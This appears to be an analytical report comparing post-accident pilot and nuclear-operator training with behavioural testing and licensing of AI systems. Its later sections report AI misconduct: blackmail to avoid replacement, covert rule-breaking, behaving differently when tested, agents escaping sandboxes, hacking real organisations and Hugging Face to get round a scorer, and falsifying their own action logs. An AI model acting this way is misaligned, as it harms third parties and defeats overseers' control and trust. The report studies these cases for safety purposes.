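When nobody knows the mechanism or the relevant causes, testers can deliberately vary the conditions. If they draw kinds of situation at random from a large set, each kind counts as one trial, so three hundred runs of a single exercise are still only one trial. Success in 59 different kinds supports a failure rate below 5 per cent for further kinds drawn from the same set. The NRC's random selection of written questions follows this logic, but only for the material in its catalogue.

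Variety in training can also help. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) describes an experiment with two models that answer questions about images. The researchers trained them on some types of misleading correlation and tested them on others. The more types the models trained on, the better they did on the types they had not seen, but they became less accurate on images without a misleading cue.

The types of problem in that test still came from the same collection as those in training, so success on it is weak evidence of success on a different kind of problem. The benefit was similarly narrow for Landman's pilots. Varied practice with engine and rudder failures did not make them clearly better at identifying a false speed reading.

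## Did the changes to training and testing after the accidents work?

After Air France 447 and Colgan 3407, regulators in Europe and the United States made airline pilots practise handling the stalls and false airspeed readings that those crews had failed to manage. Adding the latest accident to the syllabus helps crews in a different emergency only if the practice carries over. Other reforms, particularly in nuclear plants after 1979, gave crews methods that were supposed to work even for faults nobody had listed.

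### Stalls and false speeds join the syllabus

An upset is an unintended departure from an aircraft's normal attitudes and speeds, such as a stall. Upset training was proposed well before the Air France and Colgan crashes. After an American Eagle aircraft crashed in 1994, an FAA review team recommended training in extreme attitudes, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The FAA required such training only after the Colgan crash, when Congress ordered it to. The agency issued the rule in 2013 and gave airlines until March 2019 to comply.

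Under this rule, pilots in a simulator fly by hand at low speed and without a reliable airspeed reading, recover from upsets, and experience a full stall with an instructor's guidance. They repeat these exercises every two years. In Europe, EASA made upset training part of airlines' regular training in 2016. Since December 2019, new airline pilots there must also practise upsets in a real aeroplane for at least three hours. *Worth the Wait* (Rosenkrans, 2013) described how quickly upset training had gone from a subject for a few specialists to one for international standards.

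The simulators had to change too. Manufacturers have little flight-test data from deep stalls, so pilots had traditionally qualified in simulators only within the normal range of flight. One remedy is to blend a separate stall model into the manufacturer's software. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, this model represents the typical behaviour of the aircraft type, and test pilots then judge the result.

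The reforms also corrected how pilots were taught to recover from a stall. Instructors used to teach them to apply full power first and try to lose as little height as possible, but pilots now learn to reduce the angle of attack first. The Flight Safety Foundation adds that some pilots had learned upset recoveries that worked in the simulator but would not work in the aircraft.

An earlier upset course, which American Airlines introduced in the 1990s, was linked to a fatal crash. The course encouraged pilots to use the rudder in some recoveries. On 12 November 2001, the copilot of the airline's flight 587 flew into another aircraft's wake and pushed the rudder pedals hard from side to side. The fin broke off the Airbus A300, and 265 people died. The NTSB blamed the copilot's unnecessary rudder inputs, and named the course and the design of the rudder controls as contributing factors.

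### Does upset training work, and does it last?

Airlines were teaching upset recovery in simulators before anyone had shown that the skill carried over to real flight. Rogers, Boquet and colleagues studied the question for the FAA and apparently found no earlier research showing that it did.

In another FAA experiment, Leland, Rogers and colleagues trained one group of pilots in an expensive, advanced simulator and another on desktop computers running Microsoft Flight Simulator. When tested on upsets in a real light aircraft, both groups did better than pilots with no upset training, but not as well as the researchers had hoped. The advanced-simulator group lost less height than the desktop group in three of the four upsets, though its advantage was smaller than the researchers had expected (Flight Safety Foundation, 2009).

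Calspan, a company that trains pilots in aircraft with programmable handling, ran six studies between 1998 and 2012. The first compared five groups of airline pilots who had prepared in different ways, and found no significant difference in how well they recovered. With only eight pilots in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

More recent training looks better in the short term. In a stall experiment reported in *Negative transfer of training* (Landman, Mol and colleagues, 2022), 40 airline pilots improved on nearly every measure after 30 minutes of practice. But they all received some form of stall training, so part of the improvement may have come from getting used to the simulator and the test. The researchers recommend training pilots with both stalls they fly into themselves and surprise stalls.

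Pilots may well do better the day after upset training, but none of these experiments shows how much they remember after months of ordinary flying. The US rule leaves two years between sessions, although Mengelkoch's 1971 study found that people's memory for procedures had faded badly after four months.

### Have loss-of-control accidents become rarer?

Loss of control in flight, in which a crew can no longer keep the aircraft on its intended path, used to kill more people than any other type of airline accident. It killed 1,396 people on board large Western-built jets from 2006 to 2015, more than half the total, according to Boeing figures reported by the Flight Safety Foundation.

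These accidents have become much rarer. Werfelman (2018), also using Boeing's data, reported 14 from 2008 to 2017. The regional tables in Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) add up to six fatal ones from 2016 to 2025, a fall of 57 per cent, though the two periods overlap by two years.

But fatal accidents of all kinds also fell by about half between 2006–2015 and 2016–2025, while the number of flights rose by 22 per cent. If upset training were the main cause, loss-of-control accidents should have fallen much faster than accidents it does little to prevent, such as runway accidents. These figures show at most a small difference. The latest decade also includes more than three years before the US deadline.

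With so few accidents, the way investigators classify each one matters. The two 737 MAX crashes had the same technical cause, but Boeing seems to count them differently. The table for eastern and southern Africa lists one fatal accident, a system failure with 157 deaths, which must be Ethiopian 302. The Asia-Pacific table, which covers Lion Air, lists no fatal system failures, so Lion Air 610 is probably one of its two loss-of-control accidents. Boeing also leaves out accidents whose cause is still unknown.

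The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), reported no loss-of-control accidents in 2025 and said the only earlier year without one was 2020. The figure covers propeller aircraft as well as jets, but it is provisional. IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) uses "Other End State" for accidents that cannot yet be classified, and this category accounted for most of the 394 deaths on board that year. By the end of 2025, investigators had published final reports on only three of the year's 51 accidents, so some of the rest could still turn out to involve a loss of control.

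Newer aircraft are a plausible rival explanation. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) calculates that the rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents is 91 per cent lower in jets with electronic flight controls and automatic protection than in the previous generation. The newer jets made 59 per cent of flights in 2025. Suppose their share had been 40 per cent ten years earlier, and take the older generation's accident rate as 1:

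average rate at 40 per cent: 1 − 0.91 × 0.40 ≈ 0.64

average rate at 59 per cent: 1 − 0.91 × 0.59 ≈ 0.46

The average rate would then fall by about 27 per cent without any change in training. The real effect of new aircraft is probably smaller, because the older generation flew in decades when training and other safety measures were worse. Airbus also has an interest in the comparison, since its aircraft made 79 per cent of the newer generation's flights in 2025. The aircraft on flight 447 belonged to the newer generation, but it lost its automatic protection when the speed readings failed.

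The flight 447 accident also led directly to equipment changes. In August 2009 EASA ordered airlines with the suspect type of speed probe on their A330s and A340s to replace at least two of the three with another manufacturer's. Crews have therefore probably had fewer chances to mishandle the fault, so the lack of a similar accident since then is weak evidence that they would now handle it better. BEA made 41 recommendations on subjects from cockpit design to the supervision of airlines, which makes it even harder to isolate the effect of training.

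### Preparing pilots for what is not listed

Evidence-based training, which the United Nations' aviation agency set out in 2013, is meant to rely less on a fixed list of manoeuvres. Its designers used accident reports and data from ordinary flights to identify the skills that crews most need. Instructors grade general competencies, such as problem solving, managing workload and flying by hand, while the crew deal with a realistic flight that changes from one session to the next. Crews still practise set manoeuvres for part of the programme. European rules adopted in 2020 allow approved airlines to use this training in place of traditional proficiency checks.

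The name "evidence-based training" refers to the evidence its designers used to choose the content. No published comparison appears to show that airlines using it have fewer accidents. It also still certifies pilots by their behaviour, because an instructor who sees a pilot solve problems well in one scenario has to assume that the skill will carry over to another. Landman's experiment with varied practice supports this assumption only in part, because the benefit did not extend to a false speed reading.

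Michael Gillen tested training for startle on 40 crews from a major US airline. *Training for Startle* (Jackman, 2017) describes how some of the crews received a briefing and an hour of simulator practice in a routine for any sudden emergency. In this routine, pilots put the nose on the horizon, set 80 per cent power and level the wings before analysing the problem. Half the crews then faced iced speed probes in cruise, much as on flight 447. The others had a landing-gear warning on approach while running short of fuel.

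| Average score out of 5 | With training | Without training |
|---|---|---|
| Iced probes in cruise | 3.72 | 2.67 |
| Gear warning and low fuel | 3.70 | 2.60 |

Gillen treated a score of 3 as the standard for an airline pilot's certificate. Every crew recovered, but the untrained crews, who flew passengers for a living, averaged below that standard in both emergencies. This supports the view that a valid licence can overstate how well a crew will handle an unexpected event.

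The training helped about equally in two very different situations, as a general method should. But only the trained crews had an extra hour in the simulator, so the practice itself may explain part of the benefit. Gillen's routine begins with actions that steady the aircraft, whereas the breathing and call-out routine that Landman's team tested made pilots slower to take control. Putting the nose on the horizon would have ended the climb on flight 447 before anyone had worked out what was wrong.

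### How a symptom-based procedure works

Nuclear regulators adopted a general method much earlier. On 5 April 1979, eight days after the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC told the operators of B&W reactors to keep high-pressure injection on until the coolant was at least 50 degrees Fahrenheit (28 Celsius) below its boiling point, unless the low-pressure pumps had reliably taken over. Bert Dunn had proposed essentially the same rule 14 months earlier.

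Over the next few years, the owners of each type of reactor rewrote their emergency procedures around a few conditions that keep the fuel cool and the radioactive material contained. At Three Mile Island, such a procedure would have taken the crew through roughly these steps:

1. Confirm that the chain reaction has stopped. It had.
2. Compare the coolant's temperature with its boiling point at the measured pressure. At the plant's normal pressure, water boils at about 342 degrees Celsius. About six minutes into the accident, the pressure had fallen so far that it boiled at roughly 306 degrees, and the coolant was about that hot.
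3. Because the margin has gone, run the injection pumps at full flow, whatever the pressuriser gauge shows.
4. Check that water is reaching the steam generators. For the first eight minutes it was not, so this step could have revealed the closed valves sooner.
5. Shut off possible leaks, including the relief valve's pipe, and watch whether the pressure recovers.
6. Reduce the injection only when the coolant is safely below its boiling point again.

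None of these steps requires the crew to know that the relief valve has stuck. Even if the crew had never closed the block valve, the pumps could at first have replaced water faster than the system lost it. They could supply about 1,000 gallons a minute, and the system lost an average of about 320 a minute over the first 100 minutes. The procedure also settles the conflict that misled the crew by putting the danger of boiling ahead of the danger of going solid.

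Plants also installed displays showing how close the reactor's cooling water was to boiling, gauges for the water level in the reactor vessel, and indicators showing whether a relief valve was actually open. A 1987 rule gave plants until 1991 to provide suitable simulators, which in most cases meant a copy of their own control room. In December 1979 the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and circulate incident reports. The NRC set up its own office to analyse incidents and chose Carlyle Michelson, the engineer whose warning about the pressuriser level had gone unheeded, to lead it.

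An emergency on 9 June 1985 severely tested these reforms at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where the earlier incident had taken place. The reactor lost its entire supply of feedwater, partly because an operator pressed the wrong buttons, and the relief valve again failed to close properly. This time the crew had learned the lesson about the valve, and an operator closed the block valve as a precaution. When the steam generators ran dry, the procedure was to cool the core directly by injecting water and letting it escape through the relief valve. The shift supervisor did not follow it, because colleagues seemed close to restarting the feedwater pumps and the procedure would have spilled radioactive water inside the containment building. The crew restored the supply after about 12 minutes, and the core was unharmed.

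Nuclear plants have had far fewer disturbances since Three Mile Island. According to industry figures, the average US reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980, but less than one a year by the late 1990s. The NRC's count of significant events fell from more than two per reactor in 1985 to fewer than one for every ten reactors in the 2000s. These figures mainly reflect better equipment and maintenance, and do not measure how well crews respond to unfamiliar faults.

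No US power reactor has melted down since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, but this is weaker evidence that the changes worked than it sounds. US plants had run for roughly 450 reactor-years before the accident and have run for about 4,500 since. If the risk per reactor-year had never changed, a single accident would still have had about a 9 per cent chance of falling in the first 450 reactor-years.

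### Fukushima and the loss of instruments

A crew can follow a symptom-based procedure only if it can see the symptoms. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The three running reactors shut down automatically and the emergency generators started. About 50 minutes later a tsunami flooded the generators and much of the electrical equipment. Units 1 and 2 lost their batteries too, so the instruments and lights in their shared control room went out.

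Unit 1 had an isolation condenser, which can cool the reactor without pumps. The operators had been turning it on and off, as their procedure required, to keep the reactor from cooling too quickly. It was off when the tsunami struck. Without power, they could not tell whether its valves were open, and managers elsewhere on the site believed for hours that it was working.

That evening, workers at Fukushima connected batteries to the gauge for the water over the core, an instrument the operators at Three Mile Island had lacked. The gauge misled the Fukushima operators by showing a level above the fuel. It compares the reactor's water with a column of water in a separate pipe, and heat had boiled away some of that column, so the reading was too high. The fuel had probably already begun to melt.

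A crew in this position cannot start a symptom-based procedure because they cannot answer its first questions. Japanese investigators found that the plant's manuals for severe accidents also assumed working instruments. The danger of flooding had been partly foreseen, since a 2008 calculation for the plant's owner, TEPCO, had produced a tsunami height of up to 15.7 metres.

TEPCO's other plant in the area, Fukushima Daini, fared better. The tsunami disabled the normal cooling of three of its four reactors, but one outside power line survived and the control rooms kept their instruments, so the operators could follow the state of each reactor. Workers laid about nine kilometres of heavy cable to restore power to the pumps, and all four reactors were in a safe, cold state by 15 March. The damage was also less severe than at Daiichi, so the comparison does not show how much the procedures themselves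 helped, but it does show how much they depend on power and instrument readings.

In March 2012 the NRC ordered US plants to prepare for a long loss of power from any cause. Plants bought portable pumps and generators, and the industry set up two depots that can send more equipment within 24 hours. New guidelines explain how to read essential instruments with hand-held meters if the control room loses power. Japan created a new regulator in 2012 and issued stricter rules on tsunamis, backup power and severe accidents in 2013. These arrangements have been tested in drills but not in an accident on the scale of Fukushima.

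### Does reform always prepare for the previous accident?

The complaint that these changes address only past accidents is partly fair. The stall training introduced after 2009 did not cover an automatic system that repeatedly pushes the nose down, and the FAA added simulator practice for this only after the two 737 MAX crashes. The portable generators arrived only after Fukushima. If every accident differed from all earlier ones, adding each one to the syllabus would never help the next crew.

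But many accidents repeat earlier ones. Three Mile Island repeated Davis-Besse, and false airspeed readings had led crews into stalls in 1974 and 1996, before Air France 447. Preparing properly for the previous accident might have prevented some of the worst cases. The reforms were often delayed. After the American Eagle crash, an FAA team recommended upset training, but it was still not compulsory when the Colgan aircraft crashed more than 14 years later.

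General methods seem more likely to help with new faults, because a crew can use them without a diagnosis. The evidence for them is encouraging but limited, and comes mainly from small experiments and a few real emergencies, such as the one at Davis-Besse in 1985. The methods also depend on equipment that can fail. Symptom-based procedures relied on the instruments having power, and Gillen's routine relies on an accurate display of the aircraft's attitude. Instructors can look for such dependencies before an accident, for example by switching off the instruments in a simulator and seeing what the crew can still do.

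## How do AI systems that passed their tests behave when conditions change?

In new conditions, an AI system can fail by losing its skill and acting badly or not at all, or by keeping its skill and using it for something its developers did not want. We can learn little about the second kind of failure from the accidents, because every crew was trying to land safely or keep the reactor cool. Examiners of pilots can mostly assume that the pilots have the right aims and test their skill, but examiners of AI systems need evidence of both.

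### Skill in unfamiliar games

The ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests of how well AI systems learn new tasks, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Each environment in the test is a small game on a grid of coloured cells. The player presses one of a few keys or selects a cell, then sees what changes. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or what counts as winning. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make every game unlike existing video games and the others in the set. Official scores come from private games designed to differ from the 25 public ones.

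The score rewards quick learning as well as success. For each level a system completes, the foundation compares the number of actions it took with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 per cent on the level, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1 per cent. A cap limits the credit for beating the baseline, and later levels count for more.

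At the release, the best of the leading models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. That is poor even allowing for the squaring, which can make a mediocre performance look terrible. Testers stop a system after five times the human number of actions, so a completed level is worth at least about 4 per cent. In a game with five levels, the first two carry 3/15 of the weight. A system that finished only those two levels of every game, at the slowest pace allowed, would have scored 0.04 × 3/15, or 0.8 per cent.

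Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, and the Standard one lets every model carry forward only the notes it writes. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. With that harness, it also used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96 per cent of levels.

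Scores depend heavily on the harness, and comparisons often overlook this. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although the lower figure came from the Standard harness. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had reported 38.3 per cent for Sol with its own settings. Much of Sol's apparent lack of skill was therefore a lack of memory. A score applies to a model and its harness together, so a developer who changes the harness can't assume that the score still applies.

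Help designed for one game may also be useless in another. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried them on the rest. One harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent in a variant of one game, but in another game the model scored 0 with or without it. The foundation concluded that models could read the grids well enough but lacked the right strategy. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues instead that the results depend on perception, not planning. If so, some of the recent progress may come from models getting better at reading coloured grids, which would help less elsewhere.

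The games leave out much of what makes a real emergency hard. Nothing changes while the model is thinking, whereas the crew of Air France 447 had less than a minute before the continuous stall warning began. The rules are fixed, each level has a definite solution, and a wrong move harms nobody. The foundation also tells the model that it is playing a game and should win, so the model doesn't have to work out what kind of situation it is in.

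The games may also be less novel than they look. While testing Google's Gemini 3 on an earlier ARC test, the foundation noticed that the model used the test's colour code correctly, although nobody had mentioned the code or the test. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the model had trained on similar puzzles. The format of ARC-AGI-3 has been public since March, and outsiders cannot check how many similar games Astra was trained on. When the foundation says that people can solve every game, it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each one finished it.

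Even with these reservations, the results show that some AI systems can learn new rules, at least in small, closed worlds, where the best system now learns them faster than most people do.

### The agent that ran past the coin

An AI system can stay skilful when conditions change and still do the wrong thing. In the standard demonstration, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) trained a small neural network to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. They rewarded the agent only for reaching the coin, which was at the far right of every training level, next to a wall. The agent learned to reach it reliably, so an examiner using similar levels would have passed it.

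The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system stays skilful in new conditions but pursues an unintended goal. In training, running to the right had earned exactly the same reward as getting the coin, so the agent earned nothing extra for pursuing the intended goal.

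The researchers made the end wall passable to find out what the agent had learned. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. Yet the part of the system that predicts future reward gave its highest values just before the wall. Two parts of the same system had learned different substitutes for the coin, so it may be misleading to speak of the agent as having a single aim.

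The operators at Three Mile Island also relied on a substitute, the water level in the pressuriser, which in their experience had always matched the amount of coolant. But they watched it to protect the reactor, and would have disregarded it if they had known the core was uncovered. Nothing suggests that the CoinRun agent had a further aim that could have led it to correct its mistake.

More varied training helped a great deal. When Langosco's team placed the coin randomly in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent missed it far less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that scattering coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent that kept learning in the changed levels, without any reward there, also pursued the coin. These remedies are easy to apply when developers know that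 the coin's position matters or can let the agent practise in the new conditions, but they can do neither for a change that nobody has foreseen.

### Refusing in conversation, acting with tools

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, mostly in conversation. Many of these models now work as agents, which can also take actions through software tools, such as placing a trade or changing a student's grade. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether the refusals carry over to these actions.

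The researchers wrote 384 harmful requests, each in three versions: one for plain conversation, one for a model with tools, and one that added pressure to use the tools. A program checked every action against a list of 20 forbidden ones, such as requesting protected medical data. Among the requests that a model had refused in conversation, the researchers counted how many led to a forbidden action once the model had tools.

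| Model | Harmful requests refused in conversation | Share of those that led to a forbidden action with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3% | 13.2% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% |

Qwen and Llama refused about equally often in conversation, but Qwen's refusals failed to carry over to tool use more than twice as often as Llama's. A test in conversation alone would have rated them as equally safe. Command R looks the safest with tools only because it rarely used them. It acted on 11 per cent of the harmful requests, and every one of those actions was forbidden.

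The researchers also looked for the cause inside the models and found that a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal became weaker in four of the five when tools were available. Restoring it eliminated between 13 and 90 per cent of the forbidden actions, depending on the model, mostly because the model then took no action at all. Adding safety reminders to the models' standing instructions reduced the problem in all five, though only very slightly in Mistral.

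As in Casner's experiment with the 747 pilots, more than one thing changed at once. The versions for models with tools mentioned those tools by name, so the wording may account for some of the difference. The five models are also fairly small, and none is among today's leading systems.

Other studies suggest that the gap extends beyond these models. *Mind the GAP* (2026) found it in all the leading models it tested. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), identical prompts produced no violations in conversation but violation rates of up to 85 per cent when the models could use tools. *AgentBoundary* (2026) used 2,787 groups of related tasks to test whether agents complete authorised work and avoid hidden harm. No system did both reliably. Adding a component that corrects the agent's reasoning helped all ten systems tested complete more of the authorised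 work, and eight of them did so without becoming worse at avoiding hidden harm.

A change of language can have a similar effect. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach found that GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1 per cent of a set of harmful requests in English. When they translated each request into several languages that are rare in training data, it complied with 79 per cent in at least one of them. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the figure does not describe current models, but it shows that refusals learned mainly in English could fail in other languages.

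These failures fit neither category neatly. The models could recognise a harmful request, since they had refused it in conversation, and nothing suggests that they were pursuing some other aim. The closest parallel is the Air France pilots, who had learned a correct response in a simulator exercise but did not use it in another setting.

### When a model recognises the test

Pilots do better when they know which failure is coming, and a model may also behave better when it detects that it is in a test. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, calls such detection "evaluation awareness". In 2025, Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish test material from records of real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for people.

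In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, published an experiment on covert actions, such as hiding a broken rule from the user. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written rules against deception before it acted. In 26 evaluations that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. However, the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. The researchers found evidence that awareness of a test made covert actions rarer and that unawareness made them more common, so some of the improvement may disappear in real use.

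Anthropic had reported a larger difference in June 2025. Its researchers gave Claude Opus 4 a fictional office job and an opportunity to blackmail a manager who planned to replace it. The model chose blackmail in 55.1 per cent of runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of runs where it wrote that it was in a test. This is only a correlation, because whatever led the model to call the situation real may also have affected what it did.

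Tests of pilots and of AI models can both leave out a condition that matters in operation, which makes the results better than they would otherwise be. Expecting an engine failure only makes a pilot better prepared, because he wants to keep the aircraft flying whether or not an examiner is watching. But when a model recognises a test, this may change which action it chooses as well as how well it performs that action.

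Examiners also know what they have told a pilot and can hide the next failure from him, but they cannot be sure what a model has noticed. Its written reasoning may show that it has recognised the test, though it may also have done so without mentioning it.

Conversely, models can mistake a real situation for a test, which an airline pilot with passengers on board would be unlikely to do.

### Real systems mistaken for an exercise

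In several of Anthropic's security evaluations in 2026, models had to break into practice computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that everything was simulated and that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how models then gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

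The conditions differed from what Anthropic had assumed in the most basic way, and the models had false information about them. But three models reacted differently as signs emerged that the targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company's system, and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. One of its reasons was that the computers gave the year as 2026, which was correct. Software it published ran on 15 real systems.
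- An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, though only after it had broken in.

Mythos 5 explained away the evidence much as the managers at Three Mile Island dismissed core temperatures that contradicted their belief. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' aims. False instructions do explain much of what happened, but they explain less of what Opus 4.7 did. Anthropic says Opus 4.7 continued because it assumed the real company was part of the challenge, but elsewhere in the same account Anthropic attributes this reasoning to only two of the four runs.

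The newest model behaved best, which may indicate progress, but Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. The incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. The rate at which models misbehave when they reach real systems cannot be calculated from these figures, because the review does not give the number of runs in which a model had the same opportunity.

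A larger search later found a fourth incident with the same cause. Anthropic reported no other cases as severe and has arranged for METR to investigate independently. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accessed outside systems in January, and nobody noticed until August. Between those dates, METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the model's sabotage risk. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. The January incident happened in a test, not in public use, so it does not contradict that record. But it does show that a lack of known incidents is only reassuring if monitoring would have detected them.

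### Hundreds of agents on impossible tasks

In a much larger incident in July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep separate and offline during security evaluations found ways to communicate, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most took no part, though many may never have found the messages. Some agents that did find them refused to join.

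OpenAI had tested the isolation and wrongly believed that it worked. Some of the tasks were also unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed. The agents seldom gave up, and as they spent more effort on a task, some turned to riskier methods. This is some of the clearest evidence so far that good behaviour can fail over a long task.

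Recognising the test made the agents' behaviour worse in this case. Many already had the answer they needed but expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained it. They continued the attack for days to get round this check, which OpenAI had not included. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, whereas OpenAI put more weight on their search for solutions. On either account, the agents recognised that they were being evaluated and behaved badly in order to pass. Examiners therefore can't assume that a model will behave well whenever it recognises a test.

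The incident is only partly like the CoinRun experiment, in which the reward was right but the agent learned the wrong aim from it. OpenAI found that attempts to get round the rules had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training had reinforced them. The agents may therefore have learned to cheat from the reward itself, in which case their behaviour was partly a continuation of something they had practised.

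METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, whereas a pilot cannot edit the simulator's recording of his check flight. METR's findings are limited because its three investigators had so much material that they had to rely heavily on AI agents, which often made mistakes.

As at Davis-Besse, there had been a warning. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what this meant.

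The evaluations ran without several safeguards that protect OpenAI's public products. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise computer systems during the same kind of task, and found that the standard ChatGPT instructions and harness could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. If the measurement is right, this is reassuring about the public product. It also means that a model's good behaviour can depend heavily on the software and instructions around it, so results obtained with one set may not apply to another. OpenAI made the measurement after the incident, on tasks it now knew to be dangerous, so it provides little evidence of how well the same safeguards would work in a situation nobody at OpenAI had thought of.

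## Do the accidents count against certifying AI systems by their behaviour?

Several groups want to license AI systems much as states license drivers, doctors and pilots. Air France 447 and Three Mile Island seem to count against the idea, because nobody could have predicted from the crews' licences how the crews would act. How much the accidents count against it depends on what an AI licence would have in common with a human one.

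### Who wants to license AI systems, and who objects

Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle of the University of Michigan proposed a licensing test for self-driving cars in 2015. One of their reasons was that sensors, maps and software differ between manufacturers, so the cars will perform differently on the road, as people do (Degroat, 2015, *Driver's licenses for self-driving cars?*). Henry Liu, who runs Mcity, the university's test site for automated vehicles, has since called for a national test. He told Fortune (2024) that it would keep poor systems off the road, but that no test could prevent every crash. According to an opinion piece in The Hill, Mcity's own test has already exposed several faults in commercial systems. Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* that familiar routines such as driving exams may build more public trust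 than technical checklists, though a test can increase trust without showing much about safety.

The most detailed proposals come from medicine. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) argue that the rules for medical devices suit narrow tools, whereas a language model does many of the things a clinician does. According to a summary by Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, they would replace these rules with board examinations for AI, a supervised "residency" in accredited hospitals, a defined scope of practice, yearly retesting, and a board that can suspend the licence.

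Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a similar plan in April 2026. Bergman told Penn LDI that a system would first have to match or beat the median recent human candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing examination. Bressman favours licensing, but in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026) he writes that passing such an exam is no longer a meaningful benchmark, because models can answer the questions well and still invent facts or behave erratically in practice.

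Aviation regulators have mostly treated AI as equipment. EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers systems that assist a crew or work alongside it. The developer must define the conditions in which the system is meant to operate, show that the training and test data represent them, and check in service for departures from those conditions. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety warns against personifying AI, partly because people have to remain responsible for it.

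The distinction between equipment and crew may not last long. In *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, describes a typical future case in which one of the two pilots on a long flight sleeps while the other flies with help from "the box". *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018), a NASA-funded report that Rushby co-wrote, points out that current assurance methods rely on automation handing control to a person when something goes wrong. A box that stands in for the second pilot would have to handle more problems itself.

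Alex London and David Danks of Carnegie Mellon University object to the licensing model in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*. They argue that a driving test assumes that a human who knows the rules and completes a simple course has the abilities needed on any road. They would approve automated vehicles more as regulators approve drugs, starting with simulations and closed tracks, moving to supervised trials on real roads, and monitoring closely after that. The approval would cover the vehicle together with the places and tasks it is meant for. A delivery van approved for a few fixed routes would need fresh evidence before it could deliver anywhere in the city, even if its software had not changed.

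### The argument, step by step

The case against behavioural certification runs as follows:

1. A licence rests on a finite set of observed tasks.
2. Licensed crews have failed in situations outside that set.
3. A licence is therefore weak evidence of behaviour in such situations.
4. AI systems will meet situations outside their tests.
5. Behavioural certification therefore gives little assurance about what they will do there.

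Examiners watch only a finite set of tasks, but a licence also depends on other facts. An American airline captain normally needs 1,500 flying hours and a medical certificate. A twelve-year-old cannot get a driving licence however well she drives, because lawmakers want a maturity that the test doesn't measure. Examiners also know a great deal about people in general, so if a learner stops for a pedestrian in a raincoat, they don't check whether she would stop for one in a costume.

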